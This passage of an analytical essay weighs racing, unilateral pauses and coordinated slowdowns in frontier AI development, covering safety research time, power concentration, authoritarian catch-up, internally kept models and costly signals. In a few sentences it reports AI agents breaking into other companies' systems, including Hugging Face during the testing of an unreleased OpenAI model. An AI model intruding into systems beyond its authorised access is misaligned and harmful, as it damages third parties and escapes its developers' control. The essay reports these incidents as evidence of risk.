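The effect on security was mixed. Anthropic worked harder to stop anyone from stealing its models, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from many smaller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

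The next set of safeguards, against state-backed attackers, looked impossible to achieve in time, and Karnofsky says the earlier urgency disappeared. The company could try measures that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or it could improve its security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the standard soon.

Karnofsky's account is useful evidence because he saw the work being done. But he also led the design of the policy's replacement, which sets more achievable targets without promising a pause, so he has an interest in finding that the old threat was unnecessary. However, he had also helped devise the original approach, so he is criticising his own work.

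Karnofsky's account doesn't establish that the threat of a pause caused the success. He attributes most of the policy's effect to everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly adopted the goal. Embarrassment at missing a public target might have been enough. The new policy will partly test this, because Anthropic now has public targets without the threat of a pause, and Karnofsky admits he can't be sure they will work as well.

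Despite the second case, a very demanding standard might still be useful in an agreement between rivals. A standard that nobody can meet for years is a poor incentive for one company, which can escape it by rewriting its policy. But a coordinated slowdown might adopt the same standard to stop everyone from going further until somebody meets it.

### Frontier models or more time

Safety researchers need models worth studying and enough time to study them. Suppose the leading developers produce a new generation of models every six months. The strategies then give their researchers different amounts of each:

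| Strategy | Models the researchers can study | Time before a stronger generation appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing responsibly | The strongest | 6 months | Product teams compete for the same staff and computing power |
| Burning a six-month lead | The strongest, until rivals catch up | 12 months, once | The developer can't use the same lead again |
| Dropping out | The developer's own ageing models, and any that rivals let it use | 6 months | Revenue falls |
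| Coordinated slowdown to half speed | The strongest | 12 months | The rules may restrict safety research too |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety research may need frontier models, because findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones and because stronger models can do some of the research themselves. Both are reasons not to drop out of frontier development completely. But they also point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

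More work on safety can't fully make up for the time lost to racing. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs put 5% of their computing power into safety. Requiring all of them to raise this to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on the share going to capability research cuts it to about 4%. The limit helps more because it makes the dangerous period almost four times as long, which gives safety research more time, whereas five times as much computing power makes that research only about 1.6 times as fast. The paper predicts that the audits in the White House accord could reduce the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

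These figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive however strong the available AI models are, which some critics of a pause deny.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Belrose said it depends on trial and error, and that a pause would confine researchers to models like GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. Belrose described the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural pause, because researchers had no general-purpose models to study. In Belrose's view, their theories from those years achieved little and sometimes misled the field.

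That history is good evidence that researchers need capable models, but weaker evidence that they stop learning from them when stronger ones don't arrive. If development paused today, researchers would still have agents to study that can carry out long tasks and have already broken into other companies' systems. Some research, such as Anthropic's trial on biological weapons, already takes too long to keep up with new models.

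Belrose is probably right that researchers learn less from each extra month with the same models. Suppose they learn half of what they can from a generation in the first six months and half of the remainder in the next six. If a race produces a new generation every six months, they learn 50% of the lessons from each one before the next appears, compared with 75% at half the speed. Over two years, researchers in the race still learn more in total, because they study four generations instead of two. But if making each generation safe depends on lessons from the previous one, the slower researchers are better prepared for each new generation.

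The benefits of a complete halt would, by the same arithmetic, diminish quickly. Researchers would have learned roughly 94% of the lessons after two years, and a third year would add less than five percentage points. If safety research depends on models in this way, pacing or a series of short pauses would be better than one long halt. Theoretical work might remain useful for longer. Passing laws and negotiating agreements also take time, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better models can't speed them up much.

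Belrose expected that a pause would, in practice, leave some countries out. The least careful researchers might move there, and those who stayed might need official permission for safety experiments. Moving abroad would be less of a problem if every major country slowed down, but the need for permission could still obstruct safety work. Anthropic exempts safety work from its waiting period, and an international agreement could do the same. But the exemption would be hard to enforce, because techniques that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful. Companies could use a broad exemption to continue their ordinary research under another name, while an exemption that is too narrow would block some of the safety research that the slowdown was meant to allow time for.

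Much of safety research is finding out whether a model is dangerous. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, this is much less useful to a developer that can't stop if the model turns out to be dangerous. Racing may therefore give a developer the best models to test while leaving it least free to act on the results.

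## Who ends up with the most capable systems

Even if the most capable models are safe, whoever controls them may gain great power over everyone else. Racing, unilateral restraint and coordinated restraint would each distribute that power differently among companies and countries.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Companies use each AI model to help build the next, so being ahead may make it easier to get further ahead. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial American lead could compound into a much larger one.

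A developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the speed of progress doubles every year. The leader's advantage, measured in months of progress at today's speed, rises from about five now to about 20 in two years, because each half-year contains more progress. A constant lead in time could therefore eventually be enough for one side to have systems that can defeat the other's.

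The lead in months can also grow if the leader has something the follower can't get, such as more chips or better models for doing research. Copying shrinks the lead. Suppose the leader's advantages widen the lead by 10% a month while copying closes 15% of it. The lead then halves in about 14 months. If the leader blocks two-thirds of the copying, the lead doubles in about 14 months instead. These rates are invented, but they show that whether the lead grows or shrinks may depend on whether followers can still learn from the leader's models.

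The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and claimed that self-improvement was widening their lead, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that, as of the second quarter, had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs. Money alone wasn't enough, since Meta had spent heavily without ever producing a leading general-purpose model.

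But neither of the two leaders has clearly pulled away from the other. In the spring, thezvi thought the persistent parity between the best models needed explaining (*AI #162*), and Epoch AI still rated Anthropic and OpenAI level in October. Some smaller developers aren't far behind. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model trails the two leaders by about six months, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). This is evidence that the leaders' lead in time isn't growing rapidly, but it is weaker evidence about their lead in capability, because a six-month lag may now mean a larger gap in capability than it did a year ago.

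Many customers don't need the best model. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. A company automating AI research, or an army looking for flaws in an enemy's software, has more reason to want the strongest system.

A company could also keep its power over customers even after rivals match its model. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur observe that models are largely interchangeable and that customers can switch easily. They expect AI companies to respond by building products and services that are harder to leave.

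### Who gains when one developer stops

If one developer stops, those that continue will develop the most capable systems. A leader that pauses long enough to lose its lead spreads capability more evenly, while a follower that drops out can leave it more concentrated. Suppose company A is three months ahead of B, which is three months ahead of C. If A pauses for three months, B catches up. If B drops out instead, A's nearest rival is C, six months behind.

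Racing to gain a lead can also concentrate power, as Carlsmith points out, even if the winner intends to burn that lead.

If all the American companies stopped developing more capable models, Chinese developers would eventually have the strongest ones. As long as those developers kept publishing the weights, anyone with enough chips could run the models, including American companies and criminals, and capability would be more widely spread than it is now. But the Chinese government might stop its companies from publishing once they were ahead, which would leave an authoritarian state in control of the strongest models.

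### How joint restraint can lead to a single project

A government can slow companies down without building any AI itself. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Such a body would leave all the developers in business.

Carlsmith reads the commentator Dean Ball as arguing that restraint implies centralisation, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that companies can keep experimenting under a regulator, as drug companies do.

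That is harder to arrange between rival countries, because neither would trust an international regulator with its secrets. If the countries shared everything, they would have less reason to keep separate projects and might merge them. If they refused to share, one might try to impose restraint on the other, which would require it to be much stronger. Carlsmith therefore sees momentum towards either a single project or a dominant state.

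| Arrangement | Who builds frontier AI | Who can stop it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation within a country | Many companies | A regulator that builds none | Companies gain influence over the regulator |
| Joint international project | One organisation | Its member governments | Whoever takes over the project controls the only frontier systems |
| Enforcement by a dominant state | Developers in that state | That state | Nobody can restrain the enforcer |

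Two well-known proposals include a period of dominance. In Amodei's "entente", democracies would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of its benefits to countries that supported their strategy. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of AI. Both plans might eventually produce restraint, but the democracies would have to race first. Other countries would then depend on their goodwill.

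Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight of an international agreement among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and including sunset clauses so that its institutions don't become entrenched. Plan A is also meant to avoid a single project, by leaving each country to regulate its own companies. An unrestrained race can also concentrate power, so a government might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy even if it didn't fear losing control of AI. But Carlsmith warns that extra time may help less with this problem than with technical research, because power can become more concentrated during a pause.

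### Whether pacing protects the companies in front

Critics on the left and the right say the leading companies want a slowdown to protect themselves from competition. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Doctorow (2026) argues that customers can easily switch chatbots. A company that spends heavily on a new model can lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, so it has to start on the next model immediately.

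The companies could benefit from agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids it, and customers could switch to open Chinese models, which Doctorow says are only four months behind. He thinks fear of superintelligence could remove both obstacles, because a frightened government might approve the agreement and ban the Chinese models. He points out that big technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly agreeing not to recruit each other's engineers.

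Smaller developers have similar worries. Bellamy told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a slowdown that companies coordinated privately would lock in the advantage of a few laboratories. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects rivals that can't compete on quality to sell themselves to the leaders or close. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow development.

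Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its rules. Consider a developer six months behind the frontier:

| Rule | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops where they are | It stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Everyone moves at half speed | It stays equally far behind in capability and needs 12 months to cover the distance |
| Only the leaders slow to half speed | It draws level in 12 months |
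| Nobody may pass today's frontier | It draws level in six months |

Bellamy has a strong objection to a rule that stops everybody, but a ceiling would help his institute catch up. OpenAI's proposed common limits are a ceiling, and if they applied at the frontier, OpenAI would have to wait while weaker competitors closed the gap.

Rules can also favour large companies by being expensive to follow, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues. If testing a model cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Bloomberg Opinion puts at $16.8 billion, but 20% of revenue for a company that makes $100 million a quarter. The venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. A law could mostly avoid putting small companies at a disadvantage by applying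 only to the most expensive models, because hardly any start-up trains models that cost billions of dollars.

Open-weight models are harder to protect from regulation. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release, so a law requiring either would effectively ban such models. That would remove some of the leading developers' cheapest competitors, even if nobody intended it.

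Doctorow and Sacks make similar accusations but describe different markets. Doctorow describes one where rivals are always about to take the leaders' customers, so the leaders would gain a lot from a freeze. Sacks describes one where two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and say they are pulling further ahead. In that market, they would give up a growing advantage by freezing, although they might still welcome a rest from competing with each other. Townhall endorses Sacks's post but also calls AI one of the most competitive industries in America.

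Sacks, who dared the two companies to slow down on their own, argues that they have commercial reasons to do it: they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike unpredictable models. Slowing down alone would not protect them from competitors, however, so a company can sincerely want common rules and still be unwilling to act first. Asking for common rules therefore reveals little about a company's motives. Proposing a limit on capabilities that lets followers catch up would be better evidence of sincerity than proposing a freeze.

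The companies' motives also don't show whether the danger is real. Doctorow treats superintelligence as hype, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being superintelligent. A rule could be necessary and still profit the leading companies. Fortune (2026) pointed out in an August headline about Sacks's criticism of Amodei that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Losing ground to authoritarian states

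Democracies could lose their lead by regulating AI when authoritarian countries don't, by giving those countries time to catch up, or by sharing methods so that an international body can approve new models. Carlsmith says that in the worst case, an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance.

Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this worry. Some consider extinction so much worse than permanent dictatorship that only extinction matters, while others doubt that any government could control superintelligence. He doesn't think either reason justifies ignoring the trade-off.

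In principle, an agreement could keep everyone at their current level of capability. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, wants the United States to negotiate with China to halt the training and release of new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. She also says America should aim to win the race if it can do so safely, according to NPR. President Trump has said that only China is happy about a slowdown.

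Under a ceiling at the American frontier, China would catch up with the United States. A freeze on both countries' progress would preserve the American lead but be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to detect Chinese progress below the frontier as well as beyond it. China would also have less reason to accept a freeze, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

Siegler compares the August lull in AI development to a Formula One race under a caution flag, when drivers follow a safety car and may not overtake. The cars bunch up, so the leader keeps first place but loses most of its margin. A ceiling would have much the same effect on the United States.

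The value of that margin depends on whether the agreement lasts. While it does, the United States loses little by letting China catch up, provided the ceiling is too low for either country to overpower the other. If the agreement collapses, the two countries resume racing from the same level, which is the situation Shulman fears.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies can also limit the release of AI without limiting its development. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

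Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months. If it stops releasing them but keeps training, after two years it will have models four generations ahead of anything it sells. It can use those models to speed up its research, and rivals can't copy them by training on their answers. Both effects would help a small lead grow. Other people would have to rely on developers that still released models, perhaps Chinese ones.

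The company could still earn some income from its best model by using it to write software or design drugs and selling the results. This would be a more extreme version of the move into other products that Narayanan and Kapur expect, and the company could end up competing with former customers who had only weaker AI.

Keeping a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but the model itself can still cause harm. The American Conservative notes that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Responding to the Axios report, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

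Regulation could widen the gap between the systems companies have and those the public can use. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler. If a rule applies only to release, a company can avoid it by using a model internally. Amodei's November proposal would also cover training and internal use, so a regulator would at least know what the company had, though it would not necessarily give anyone else access.

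### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A country might also end up far ahead of its rivals. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could then convince adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. They focus on a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let the United States get its way in every area indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, because the United States would have to reduce the harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. But an adversary that expected the United States to gain one might start a war to prevent it.

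An adversary might not distinguish between the American government and American companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

A simple promise would not be very convincing, because an aggressive government would make one too. Patell and Guest therefore examine "costly signals", which use different kinds of cost to reveal a country's intentions or change its incentives.

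| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow that it would lose its reputation by breaking | A dominant country may no longer need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive country would pay too |
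| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | An aggressive country would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | Putting valuable assets in the hands of a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk and instalment costs are weak signals of peaceful intent because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. It gets peace for now and a chance to dominate later. It would therefore accept any such costs that a peaceful government would accept, and its adversary couldn't tell the two apart.

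The other two kinds of cost can change what the country wants to do, but AI may make breaking a promise much more tempting. Suppose the country would gain 50 today by breaking one but lose 80 in trade and trust, so it keeps its word. If AI raises the gain to 500, the same loss no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". They also describe a "type shift problem", in which a country's intentions change. Voters may replace a peaceful president with an aggressive one, or the prospect of overwhelming power may change the president who made the promise.

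One way to impose a reducible cost is an escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. The assets could be AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, so the chips could stay there indefinitely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

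The United States might try to take the chips back by force. It would have to do this while attacking its adversary, before the host could destroy the chips. Choosing the size of the deposit is harder, because a sum that is enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

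A stronger approach, a "foreclosure guarantee", would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that refused to help with it, or weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Adversaries would need to verify these limits, confirm that no secret systems lacked them, and trust that the AI would not help build a successor without them. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably.

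Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI models should behave. New rules about AI weapons might backfire by giving the impression that the United States was close to building them.

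Such modest measures might be enough if an adversary is uncertain about the threat. Suppose it will attack only if it sees more than an 8% chance that America will trample it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if so, America will gain one, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to trample others. The overall chance is 10%, so the adversary attacks. If American signals reduce the 40% to 30%, the chance falls to 7.5% and it holds back. But if the adversary were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage, the signals would have to reduce the 40% to 8%. America could therefore most easily reassure its rivals before its lead became obvious.
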